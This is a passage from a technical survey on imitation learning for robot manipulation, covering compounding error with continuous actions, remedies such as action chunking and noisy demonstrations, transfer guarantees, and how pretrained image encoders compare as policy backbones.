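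Suppose a gripper reaching for a mug is 1 cm off the demonstrated path, and the policy controlling it makes that offset 10 percent larger at every step. The offset is 2.6 cm after 10 steps and 10.8 cm after 25, and the gripper misses the mug. A different policy might halve the offset at every step, making it negligible after 10. The two policies can have the same error on held-out demonstrations, because those contain no frames from 1 cm off the path.

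*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) defines compounding error by comparing two quantities. The training-distribution error is how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the states the expert visits. The execution error is the extra cost of a rollout when the policy is in control instead of the expert. Error compounds when the execution error exceeds the training-distribution error by a factor that grows with the horizon $H$.

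### Discrete actions: growth with a limit

The classical theory is fairly reassuring. Suppose a robot chooses from a short list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "close gripper", and each step of a rollout has a cost between 0 and 1. The policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Over $H$ steps, the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most $H\epsilon$, and a ruined rollout costs at most $H$, so the expected extra cost is at most $H^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and disagreement in one state in a thousand, this bound is 10 out of a possible 100.

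Simchowitz and colleagues credit Ross and Bagnell with showing in 2010 that the error grows at most polynomially with the task length $H$. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that training with the log loss, the usual loss for language models, removes this dependence on $H$ entirely in some situations.

Both results require the policy to match the expert's action exactly in most states, which is impossible when actions are continuous. If the expert moves the arm 2.000 cm and the policy moves it 2.001 cm, that counts as a disagreement. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1. From $n$ noiseless examples, a learner can come within about $1/n$ of the function, but it will almost never match it exactly. This makes $\epsilon$ equal to 1, so the upper bound of $H^2$ is vacuous.

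### Continuous actions: exponential growth

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors can become harmful even when the robot's physics is forgiving. They construct a family of control problems that are all stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when the robot receives no commands. They then consider simple policies, whose actions depend only on the current state and change smoothly with it, and whose random noise, if any, has the same spread everywhere.

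Let $\epsilon_n$ be the training-distribution error that a good learner can reach from $n$ demonstrations, up to a constant. For every method that returns a simple policy, at least one problem in the family has an execution error of at least

$$C\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

where $C$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's action can change with the state. The factor $1.05^H$ is 132 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. If $\epsilon_n$ falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$, then making the task 100 steps longer requires about 17,000 times as many demonstrations to keep this lower limit where it was. The result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations, including ones that never try to copy actions directly.

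The proof uses two systems that look the same in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Setting the free parameter of their construction to 0.4 gives two imaginary arms, A and B. Let $y$ be an offset that varies in the demonstrations and $x$ a sideways offset that is always zero in them. In one step, the arms move as follows:

$$\text{A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u_x, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + u_y$$
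$$\text{B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u_x, \qquad y' = 0.2y + u_y$$

Without control, both arms settle at zero. Arm A does so because a sideways offset changes $y$, which then pulls $x$ back. Both experts' demonstrations use $u_x = -0.6y$ and $u_y = 0$, which keeps $x$ at zero, so the recordings from the two arms are identical.

A learner that copies the experts also plays $u_x = -0.6y$. This cancels the pull of $y$ on $x$ that kept arm A stable. Because the policy is smooth, its response to a small sideways offset is roughly $a\,x$ for some number $a$, and the demonstrations contain no information about $a$. At each step, arm A then multiplies the offset by $1.4 + a$ and arm B by $-0.9 + a$:

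| Policy's response $a$ | Arm A multiplies the offset by | Arm B multiplies the offset by |
|---|---|---|
| −1.4 (arm A's expert) | 0 | −2.3 |
| −0.25 | 1.15 | −1.15 |
| 0 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 (arm B's expert) | 2.3 | 0 |

The safe values of $a$ are between −2.4 and −0.4 for arm A and between −0.1 and 1.9 for arm B, so no value is safe for both. Even with the best compromise, −0.25, a sideways error of 1 mm grows to 33 mm in 25 steps. The learner could avoid this by sending no commands, but then it would not be imitating the expert. In the full proof, part of the expert's behaviour is too complicated to learn exactly, which causes the first small sideways error.

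The learner fails because it doesn't know the dynamics. If it knew which arm it had, it could limit its search to policies that keep that arm stable. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It establishes that some stable systems behave this way, but the mug-hanging arm may not be one of them.

### Ways out

Each restriction in the definition of a simple policy suggests a way around the theorem, and two of these workarounds are already common in robotics.

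In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. If the planned actions ignore the sideways offset, the policy can't make the offset worse by reacting to it during the chunk, so the arm's own stability damps it. After 25 steps, the offset is down to about 7 percent of its original size in both arms. The chunk must be long enough for the offset to shrink, because after 8 steps in arm A it is still 17 percent larger than at the start.

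*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, sufficiently long action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. It argues that many robot arms meet this condition because the policy typically outputs a desired position for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand there and corrects disturbances on the way. This is plausible for an arm moving through free air, but less obvious once the gripper is touching the mug, which can slip.

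A diffusion policy produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps, so it can give quite different actions in the same state. Simchowitz and colleagues use a simpler system to show why this kind of randomness can help. The system's offset from its target is multiplied at each step by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. A smooth policy without this randomness lets the offset grow by at least 10 percent per step in one of the two cases. A policy that adds either 1.1 or −1.1 times the offset, chosen by coin flip, has a one-in-two chance of cancelling it at each step. After 10 steps, the chance that the offset remains is 1 in 1,024, though in that case it is about 2,700 times its initial size. A trained diffusion policy is not guaranteed to learn this strategy.

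In experiments on the hard system from the proof, the cost of rollouts with ordinary behaviour cloning rose during training while the error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and chunking improved them further. But random actions beat every learned policy, because they don't depend on the state and so can't amplify an error.

The third remedy is to change the data. If the demonstrations had included small sideways offsets, they would have shown arm A's expert responding with $-1.4x$ and arm B's with $0.9x$, and the learner could have told the two arms apart. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the demonstrated states are spread out enough, the execution error of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with $H$, even if the system is unstable without the expert.

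Without such data, the lower limit for an unstable system with enough state dimensions grows as $2^H$, up to a fixed cap, whatever method or kind of policy one uses.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues study a simple way to spread out the data by adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the expert has to recover. Earlier methods such as DAgger instead repeatedly run the learned policy and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Adding noise did about as well as these methods on a simulated running robot and was more reliable on a simulated humanoid. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes a related method, in which researchers hid part of the task information from the demonstrators, who then had to explore. Policies cloned from these demonstrators generalized better.

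It is less clear that compounding error explains why chunking works on real robot data. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built a simulated benchmark with scripted demonstrations that imitate human ones, including their smoothness, variety and occasional mistakes. On two tasks, policies that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while policies that chose 25 at a time worked. Park and Levine generated fresh demonstrations throughout training, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure.

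Park and Levine consider two explanations, compounding error and the fact that human actions depend on more than the current state. They argue against the first by citing Lazzati and colleagues (2026), who studied a policy that chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an older state. This policy matched chunking on human demonstrations, which is evidence against the idea that errors build up simply because the policy chooses more often. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism in the two-arm example, because a policy that acts only on old states also can't react at once to its latest mistake.

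### What a better encoder changes

The transfer guarantees described so far bound a model's error on new examples from the target distribution, which in behaviour cloning is the distribution of demonstrated states. During execution, the robot's own actions can take it to states outside that distribution, where the guarantees don't apply. A better encoder can therefore lower the error on demonstrated states but leave the execution error unchanged, or even raise it.

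If a better encoder halves $\epsilon_n$, the exponential part of the lower limit also halves, but making the task about 14 steps longer doubles it again, because $1.05^{14}$ is about 2. At 50 actions a second, the rate in Park and Levine's benchmark, 14 steps take less than a third of a second. The two-arm example is worse, because even a perfect fit to the demonstrations leaves the response to a sideways offset undetermined.

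An encoder could help by determining how the policy responds when the robot drifts off its path. If a camera frame from 1 cm off the path gets nearly the same features as a frame on the path, the policy will act much as it would on the path, which may be enough in a stable system. If the features encode the offset in a way that the head can use, the policy may steer back or steer further away. Pretraining on varied photographs plausibly affects which of these happens, but none of the theorems about source error or task diversity covers it.

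Held-out error can also mislead in the other direction. In Park and Levine's benchmark, policies kept improving, or at least did not get worse, long after their loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise. Training on 50,000 demonstrations of one task gave slightly worse results than training on 10,000 from the same source, and making the models four times as large did not remove the effect. One hypothesis Park and Levine offer is that an overfitted policy drifts less because it stays close to the nearest recorded motion, but they leave a proper test to later work. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee successful execution, which depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets.

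For the mug-hanging group, $\mathcal{T}$ therefore has to compare failure rates in rollouts, because comparing prediction errors on held-out demonstrations could give the wrong sign.

### Transfer guarantees for imitation

A few theorems do follow the error all the way from pretraining to execution. Arora, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, extend Maurer and colleagues' set-up, in which nature draws the tasks at random, to behaviour cloning. The frozen encoder comes from expert demonstrations of $T$ source tasks, and the new linear head from $n$ examples of the target task. Actions come from a finite list, and each step costs at most 1. Averaged over new tasks, the extra cost of a rollout is at most

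$$H^2\,(2\zeta + \epsilon_{\text{gen}})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ covers the errors from limited data and shrinks as $T$ and $n$ grow. The term $\zeta$ measures how well a shared encoder can work. With the best one, the policy gives the expert's action a probability of at least $1-\zeta$ in every state. The factor $H^2$ comes from the classical theory of discrete actions.

A 100-step rollout can have a cost of at most 100, and the term $2\zeta H^2$ reaches 100 when $\zeta$ is 0.005. The bound is therefore vacuous, even with unlimited data, unless the shared encoder supports the expert's action with more than 99.5 percent probability everywhere. The guarantee is also an average over the population, so it gives no information about how a particular target relates to the sources.

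The experiments used a simulated combination lock and a simulated swimmer that must reach a given velocity. More source experts always helped. But with only two or four experts on the swimmer, a policy trained from scratch overtook the transferred one once it had enough target data. The solvable linear networks show the same pattern, where a frozen encoder that lacks something the target task needs limits how low the error can go.

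Chan, Pereida and Bergstra (2023), in *A Statistical Guarantee for Representation Transfer in Multitask Imitation Learning*, replace the random draw with task diversity, the condition that the source tasks together exercise the features the target needs. They measure performance by the total reward of a rollout, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step and later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The policy's shortfall from the expert is then, with high probability, at most

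$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{gen}} + 2\zeta}$$

The error term $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ now has one part that falls as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of target examples, and other parts that come from the source data and grow as diversity shrinks. Each example is a single state paired with the expert's action, and the theorem assumes the examples are independent.

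With $\gamma = 0.99$, which makes roughly the next 100 steps matter, the factor in front of the square root is about 28,000. The largest possible total reward is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so the bound is informative only if the square root is below 0.0035, which requires $\epsilon_{\text{gen}} + 2\zeta$ to be below 0.0000125. If the source data are unlimited, $\zeta$ is zero, and $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ is exactly $1/\sqrt{M}$, then $M$ must exceed 6.4 billion, or about four years of continuous demonstration at 50 actions a second.

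The mug group's 100 demonstrations, at ten seconds each, contain 50,000 examples. With that much data, the bound on its shortfall would be about 1,900, even though no policy can fall short by more than 100. More data might not make the bound useful, because it also requires $\zeta$ to be below 0.00000625, a match with the expert's action of at least 99.9994 percent in every state. Foster and colleagues' result suggests that much of the factor in front of the bound comes from the method of proof, so a sharper bound may well exist.

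Chan and colleagues tested the direction of the effect, not the size of the bound, in four simulated environments: a walk across a frozen lake, a pendulum, and two running or walking figures. The source tasks came from the same environment as the target, with changes such as longer limbs or a weaker motor. With the target data held fixed, more source tasks and more data per task generally improved the policy. Transfer did better than training from scratch on the two moving figures and about as well on the simpler problems. Adding target data to a transferred policy helped only slightly.

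These results support the claim that related demonstrations can replace target demonstrations. However, the transfer was much narrower than transfer from web photographs, since source and target had the same kind of body and the same list of actions. Chan and colleagues also made the continuous controls discrete, for example by letting each joint of the moving figures push only at full strength in either direction. This satisfies the theorem's assumption of finite actions and avoids the setting in which Simchowitz and colleagues proved exponential growth. Chan and colleagues also say there is still no practical way to measure task diversity before training.

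The original task-diversity bound assumes that all tasks share one input distribution. This is especially unrealistic in control, because the policy helps determine which states occur. Zhang, Lee and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2024 bound, and illustrate the problem with a system that multiplies its state by a fixed amount at each step and adds noise. If the noise has variance 1, the state's long-run variance is 1.33 with a multiplier of 0.5 and 5.26 with a multiplier of 0.9. Two policies for the same robot arm can differ in this way, so two tasks rarely share a distribution of states. However, their theorem bounds only the prediction error on the target data, not the policy's performance in rollouts.

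Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues bound a rollout's deviation from the expert in terms of the error on demonstrated states, and any supervised-learning guarantee can bound that error. Combining a transfer bound for the encoder with long chunks on a stable arm would therefore probably give a transfer guarantee for execution with continuous actions, though neither paper does this. The combined bound would still contain the unknown diversity $\nu$. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* describes the theoretical limits of behaviour cloning on a single task as settled, but calls generalization across tasks "understudied".

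## What pretrained image encoders carry over to robot manipulation

Researchers can compare image encoders by building the same policy on each and measuring its success rate. If some property of an encoder predicted that rate, the mug-hanging group could measure the property for each candidate and skip most of the rollouts. Studies since 2022 suggest five such properties: how well an encoder recognizes categories, separates objects, records exact positions, distinguishes the stages of a task, and represents contact between surfaces. The evidence is strongest for exact position, but no property has predicted success across every simulator, robot and training method.

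### Early gains and a stronger baseline

Nair et al. (2022) trained the R3M encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of daily activities. The training gave similar features to frames close together in time, matched videos with written descriptions, and pushed most features toward zero to keep the representation compact. They then froze the encoder and trained policies on top of it. On 12 simulated tasks, R3M improved success by more than 20 percent over training from scratch, and by more than 10 percent over CLIP, which learns by matching images with captions, and MoCo, a contrastive encoder. With R3M, a real arm learned several tasks in a cluttered apartment from 20 demonstrations.

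*Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (2023) introduced VC-1, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images from human video and ImageNet. No encoder did best on every benchmark in the CortexBench collection. VC-1 matched or beat the best earlier result on each one, but only after further training to adapt it to that benchmark.

In *On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (2022), Hansen, Yuan and colleagues trained a shallow convolutional network from random weights on randomly altered copies of the robot's images. It did about as well as three kinds of frozen pretrained encoder, including R3M, across several learning algorithms and task domains, in simulation and on a real robot. Some of the earlier gains over training from scratch therefore probably came from comparison with a weak baseline. Hansen and colleagues attributed the pretrained encoders' lack of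 advantage to the difference between web or video images and robot scenes, and found that fine-tuning reduced the problem.

Researchers later studied why some pretrained encoders do better than others. Dasari and colleagues found in 2023 that the composition of the pretraining data mattered more than its size. According to He and Xu, Dasari and colleagues' work also showed that a tuned baseline trained only on target data can match pretrained encoders. Burns and colleagues found that how well policies cope with changed scenes depended on emergent segmentation, which is how well an encoder's attention outlines objects without being trained to. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide. Schneider and colleagues found that pretrained encoders helped little in model-based reinforcement learning, where a robot learns by trial and error with a learned model of its surroundings.

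### Recognizing categories

*Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (Dong, Tokmakov et al., 2026) compared nine frozen encoders in three simulators, with 50 demonstrations per task. MetaWorld has 50 simple tabletop tasks, RoboCasa has 24 kitchen tasks, and SimplerEnv copies the set-ups of two real robots, a Google robot and a small arm called WidowX. The correlation between an encoder's ImageNet accuracy and its policy's success was 0.59 on MetaWorld and −0.66 on the Google robot's tasks, and it averaged −0.02 over the four sets of tasks (MetaWorld, RoboCasa and one for each SimplerEnv robot).

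The best encoder also changed with the simulator. CLIP and DINOv2 did poorly on MetaWorld, whose images look like cartoons, while DINOv2 and its predecessor did well on RoboCasa. On the WidowX tasks, R3M succeeded in 23 percent of attempts and DINOv2 in 8.5 percent. Dong and colleagues attribute R3M's higher success rate to pretraining on robot images, but Nair and colleagues trained R3M on videos of people.

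A larger comparison gives a clearer picture of what category labels contribute. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HIVE-Bench*, built one policy on 20 frozen encoders and tested it on 12 kitchen tasks for a simulated humanoid (RoboCasa-GR1) and 12 tasks for a simulated pair of arms (RoboTwin). Each success rate below rests on 1,800 rollouts but only one training run:

| Encoder | How it learned | Humanoid | Two arms |
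|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | Reconstructing scenes in 3D | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| DINOv2 | Matching views, no labels | 32.3% | 49.4% |
| DINOv3 | Matching views, no labels | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP2 | Matching images with captions | 29.1% | 44.2% |
| VC-1 | Filling in hidden image parts | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 11.4% | 21.3% |
| Supervised ViT | Naming labelled categories | 13.7% | 18.6% |

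The ViT (vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) trained on category labels ranked second to last on both sets of tasks. The rankings of all 20 encoders on the two sets agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Since the two sets differ in robot, cameras, tasks and data, we can't tell from this comparison which difference changed the rankings.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment on LIBERO, a policy with a fine-tuned DINOv2 ViT succeeded in 97.0 percent of attempts, and one with a fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-34 of about the same size succeeded in 74.5 percent. The gap can't be credited to any one cause, because the encoders differ in architecture, training objective, pretraining data and the number of patches they supply per camera view (256 for the ViT and 49 for the ResNet). When trained from random weights, the ViT did no better than the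 ResNet, so its architecture alone gave it no advantage. That comparison doesn't test whether a ViT benefits more from pretraining, which Chen and colleagues say would require a ViT pretrained on labels.

Other studies have run that control on other tasks. With frozen encoders, Liang and colleagues' DINOv2 beat a supervised ViT of the same size by 19 and 31 points. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five ViTs of about equal size on MetaWorld:

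| Encoder | Pretraining images | Labels or captions | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 142 million | None | 76.7% |
| CLIP | 400 million | Captions | 76.5% |
| Supervised ViT | 1.3 million | Categories | 68.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 1.3 million | None | 67.1% |
| MAE | 1.3 million | None | 64.8% |

Training without labels brought no advantage when the amount of data stayed the same. The two encoders trained on over 100 million images did best, but their images also came from more varied sources, so this doesn't contradict Dasari and colleagues' finding about dataset composition. The gap Chen and colleagues found may therefore be largely due to DINOv2's larger dataset.

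Poor recognition did not explain why some of Chen and colleagues' policies were weaker. A small classifier could identify the right task every time from the features of any of the four encoders, including the ImageNet ResNet, whose policy completed only 37 percent of attempts on the suite that varies the goal.

### Separating objects

Dong and colleagues also trained a light head on each frozen encoder to outline objects, and compared its accuracy with the policy's success. The correlation was 0.53 on RoboCasa but between −0.48 and 0.05 elsewhere. This doesn't refute Burns and colleagues' result, which concerned robustness to changed scenes and used the encoder's own attention. Dong and colleagues single out RoboCasa for its large shift between training and test scenes, so the one clearly positive correlation fits Burns and colleagues' account.

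Chapin, Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features*, built the separation into the encoder. They added a slot attention module that compresses DINOv2's features for 196 patches into ten vectors, called slots. The slots compete for patches over several rounds, so each tends to cover a single object or the background. Because the base encoder stayed frozen, comparing it with and without slots isolates the effect of the added module and its training.

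On a real arm with four tasks and 50 demonstrations each, the slot version succeeded in 28 percent of attempts when the researchers added unfamiliar objects or changed textures, against 7 percent for plain DINOv2. In MetaWorld, slots helped with new textures (48 percent against 27) and new lighting (71 against 52). They hurt when extra objects appeared (21 against 39), because the number of slots is fixed and some must cover an irrelevant object along with the gripper or target.

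In a version pretrained on robot video, increasing the number of slots from 10 to 20 raised success in scenes with extra objects to about 60 percent. It lowered success in ordinary scenes from 76 to about 61 percent, probably because the encoder then split single objects into parts. The mug group would have to choose the number of slots without knowing how cluttered the kitchen will be.

In that version, pretraining on a weighted mix of three robot datasets gave 56 percent success on the real tasks, compared with 26, 38 and 45 percent for the datasets individually. This result also bears on Dasari and colleagues' claim about data. Variety may explain the gain, though the mix could also draw on more data.

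Chapin and colleagues tried a segmentation model that cut out each object and passed on its appearance but not its coordinates, and they did not get an effective policy. They blame the missing coordinates, along with masks that flickered from frame to frame and slow computation.

### Keeping exact positions

Many early comparisons averaged an image's patch features into one vector, which loses much of the information about where things are. When Liang and colleagues retrained their policy on such averages, its success rate on the humanoid's kitchen tasks fell from 32.3 to 9.9 percent with DINOv2 and from 31.2 to 6.4 percent with DINOv3. An averaged vector may indicate that there is a mug on the table, but the policy also needs the handle's location.

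*Patch Policy* (2026) shows that the benefit of giving a policy all of an encoder's patch features, instead of a single vector, depends on the task. With the frozen encoder WebSSL, a diffusion policy placed an average of 1.73 cubes in a simulated task when it received all patches and 0.21 when it received a single vector. The two versions performed about equally at pushing a T-shaped block and on LIBERO's goal suite. On a real arm, policies using patch features completed 49 of 60 attempts at inserting a cable, collecting pens and hanging a tool, and policies using single vectors completed 39. The advantage was smallest on the cable, which had to fit within about 2 mm. Policies using patch features inserted it in 14 of 20 attempts and those using single vectors in 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

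Compressing image patches before they reach the policy can work better than passing on all of them. Chen and colleagues' small policy had a success rate of 83.2 percent on LIBERO when it received all 256 patches per view. Success rose to 97.0 percent when a learned module first compressed the patches into 48 vectors, using the instruction to choose what to keep. The gain was largest on the goal suite, where success rose from 55.8 to 95.8 percent. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the same image, the compressed vectors changed by 49.7 percent and the uncompressed ones by 5.4 percent. Unlike averaging, which treats every patch alike, the module can discard the kettle when the instruction mentions only the mug.

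### A score based on the state of the scene

If exact position matters, one could score an encoder by how accurately its features reveal where everything is. Dong and colleagues' proxy does this for the whole state of a simulated scene. They train two linear layers on the frozen encoder:

1. For each object, they average the features inside a box around it. A linear layer predicts the object's position, orientation, size and material.
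2. They average the features over the whole image. Another linear layer predicts the lighting, the angles of the robot's joints and the position of its gripper.

The simulator supplies the right answers. Each variable gives every encoder a raw score $r$, which is accuracy for categories like material and negative squared error for numbers like position. For each variable $v$, let $b_v$ be the best raw score that any encoder gets and $w_v$ the worst. With $K$ variables, the score of encoder $m$ is

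$$S_m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{v=1}^{K}\frac{r_{m,v} - w_v}{b_v - w_v}$$

so on each variable the best encoder gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between. Suppose three encoders have squared position errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and identify materials with 60, 90 and 80 percent accuracy. Their scores are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.33, and the second encoder wins. The numbers are relative, so adding or removing an encoder can change everybody's score.

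The correlations with policy success were:

| Measurement | MetaWorld | RoboCasa | Google robot | WidowX | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Trial policy, five demonstrations per task | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.62 | −0.13 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 | −0.02 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Depth estimation | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.48 | −0.07 |

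State prediction was the only measurement that correlated strongly with policy success in every simulator. It took about 4 minutes on one GPU for a ResNet, while training and evaluating a full MetaWorld policy took about 30 hours. The simulated score also correlated strongly with success on a real arm, in a test with five encoders and two tasks.

The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. With nine encoders, an observed correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.93. On nine of RoboCasa's 24 tasks, no encoder succeeded more than 8 percent of the time, so more than a third of the benchmark could hardly distinguish between them. The true states are also hard to obtain outside a simulator, and replacing the simulator's states with estimates from real images lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.53.

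A training experiment gives stronger support because it changes the property instead of only measuring it. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned five encoders on MetaWorld with state prediction as an extra training objective, and success rose for all five, by 2.8 to 7.2 points. This suggests that information about the state of the scene helps a policy, even if the score's rankings are less reliable on other tasks.

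Liang and colleagues tested several measurements as easier substitutes for rollouts on their 20 encoders. One of the best was an inverse-dynamics test, in which a small network receives the features of two frames 16 steps apart and must predict the movement the robot was commanded to make. The test did not rank the best encoder first or predict which encoders would gain from fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues conclude that no measurement is stable enough to replace rollouts.

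Chen and colleagues' results contain a clear example of how such a test can mislead. They trained a probe to predict the expert's actions from the visual features of each finished policy, and measured the share of the variation in those actions that it explained ($R^2$):

| Encoder | Probe's $R^2$ | Success on LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 97.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 74.5% |
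| ViT from random weights | 0.59 | 78.1% |
| ResNet from random weights | 0.54 | 82.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT, frozen | 0.24 | 77.2% |

The probe identifies the best encoder but reverses the order of the next three. A likely reason is compounding error, which a probe on recorded demonstrations can't measure.

### Telling the stages of a task apart

*When Pre-trained Visual Representations Fall Short* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2025) found that frozen encoders give nearly the same features to frames that need different actions. When a gripper stops to grasp a block, only its fingers move, and they fill few pixels. Frames of the arm descending toward the block also resemble frames of it lifting the block. The policy must then output "down" in one case and "up" in the other from almost identical features.

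To address this, they gave the policy 64 numbers computed from the current time step. They tested 14 frozen encoders on ten MetaWorld tasks with 25 demonstrations each, and the added numbers significantly improved success overall. Success also improved with encoders trained on video, including R3M, so video training had not supplied this information about time.

The clock is partly a workaround, because the frame usually shows whether the gripper holds the block. An encoder that recorded this small detail prominently might make the clock unnecessary. Time steps are also a poor measure of progress if the robot falls behind, for example after a failed grasp. Tsagkas and colleagues expect difficulty with long tasks that have several subgoals, and suggest restarting the clock after each subgoal.

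They also replaced the single vector per image with a learned module that selects relevant patches. In the original scenes, the module raised average success only from 63.1 to 66.4 percent, but it tripled success on some tasks when the lighting and table textures were changed. Encoders trained to fill in hidden image parts gained most. CLIP and a supervised ViT, whose training objectives concern the whole image, did not gain in the changed scenes. The result fits Liang and colleagues' experiments with averaging, because a selection module can help only if individual patches hold useful detail.

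### Contact

When a mug's handle meets a hook, the mug often hides the surfaces in contact. Kim, Jayaraman and Posa (2026) studied two tasks where contact is similarly hidden in *On the Utility of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Policy Learning*. In one, a simulated arm pushes a peg into a hole with 3 to 15 mm of clearance. In the other, it pushes a book into a shelf gap that is 3.5 mm too narrow for the book, so it has to pry the neighbouring books apart.

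The study compared a baseline policy, trained from scratch on colour and depth images plus its own recent actions, with versions that also received pretrained features. DINOv2 features did not improve success on the simulated book task. Features from Theia, an encoder trained to reproduce the features of CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised ViT, did not help on either simulated task but clearly helped on a real version of the book task, in 30 attempts with three unfamiliar books. Masks outlining the held object helped with the simulated book but not with the peg, whose important surfaces are hidden during insertion.

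The only addition that beat the baseline at every peg clearance was exact contact information from the simulator: where the surfaces touch, how far apart nearby surfaces are, and which way they face. Real robots don't have this information. When a separate model estimated it from depth images, the estimates still helped with the simulated book but not with the peg. On the real robot, they helped only in combination with masks. Even a well-pretrained camera-based encoder may be unable to supply what an insertion task needs, because the camera can't see the surfaces in contact.

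### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from whether the researchers froze the encoder. On MetaWorld, Dong and colleagues' frozen CLIP reached 56.2 percent and their frozen supervised ViT 65.0 percent. Fine-tuning raised CLIP by 20 points and the supervised ViT by only 3, which put CLIP ahead. Fine-tuning also helped in all ten of Liang and colleagues' tests, but by very different amounts. On the two-arm tasks, it raised VGGT-Ω from 50.0 to 76.1 percent and DINOv2 only from 49.4 to 51.6. A group that plans to fine-tune can therefore choose the wrong encoder if it relies on a ranking of frozen ones.

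The baseline matters as much. R3M looked much better than training from scratch until Hansen and colleagues improved the scratch policy, and DINOv2 may have added nothing in Kim and colleagues' work partly because their baseline was strong. Liang and colleagues compared 20 encoders and Dong and colleagues compared nine, but all were pretrained, so these comparisons rank encoders without estimating $\mathcal{T}$.

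Simulated images may also disadvantage some encoders unfairly. Kim and colleagues suggest this is why Theia, which was trained on real photographs, helped only on the real robot. Dong and colleagues give a similar explanation for CLIP's and DINOv2's results on MetaWorld. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the real and simulated book tasks also differ in their books, sensor noise and number of demonstrations. If it is right, results from simulators with crude graphics understate how much these encoders would help the mug group.

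Some disagreements between studies come from the choice of encoders. *Patch Policy* found that the ranking of five frozen encoders stayed stable across tasks and policy designs, with DINOv2 and WebSSL on top and SigLIP 2 behind. Dong and colleagues found no stable ranking among their nine. However, *Patch Policy* tested only recent, large-scale models, while Dong and colleagues included older ImageNet encoders, which did better than DINOv2 on MetaWorld. As in *Patch Policy*, DINOv2 beat SigLIP 2 in Liang and colleagues' tests, on both sets of tasks.

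Whether a frozen encoder is good enough also depends on the rest of the policy. With frozen features, *Patch Policy* reached 94 to 98 percent on LIBERO's goal suite, while Chen and colleagues' frozen DINOv2 averaged 77 percent over all four suites. *Patch Policy* used a different encoder and specified the goal as an image or a list of numbers, whereas Chen and colleagues gave a written instruction to a very small action generator. Chen and colleagues may have needed fine-tuning partly because the rest of their policy was too small to extract what it needed from fixed features.

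Encoder rankings can also change with the number of demonstrations. Liang and colleagues' main results use 500 or 1,000 per task, far more than the mug group's 100. On the two-arm tasks, SigLIP2 gained 35 points and overtook DINOv3 as the number rose from 50 to 500. The group would therefore do better to compare a few encoders that preserve patch-level detail, each fine-tuned on its own 100 demonstrations, than to pick the top encoder from a published table.

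## What vision-language models carry over to robot policies

A vision-language model (VLM) joins an image encoder to a language model, so it can answer a typed question about a photograph. Robotics groups turn VLMs into vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction such as "hang the mug on the hook" and output movements. They hope the robot will inherit what the VLM learned from the web, including the names and looks of things that no robot recording contains. Pretraining on images and text helps a great deal in simulation, but training on robot actions then damages some of the abilities they wanted the robot to inherit.

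### From text to movement

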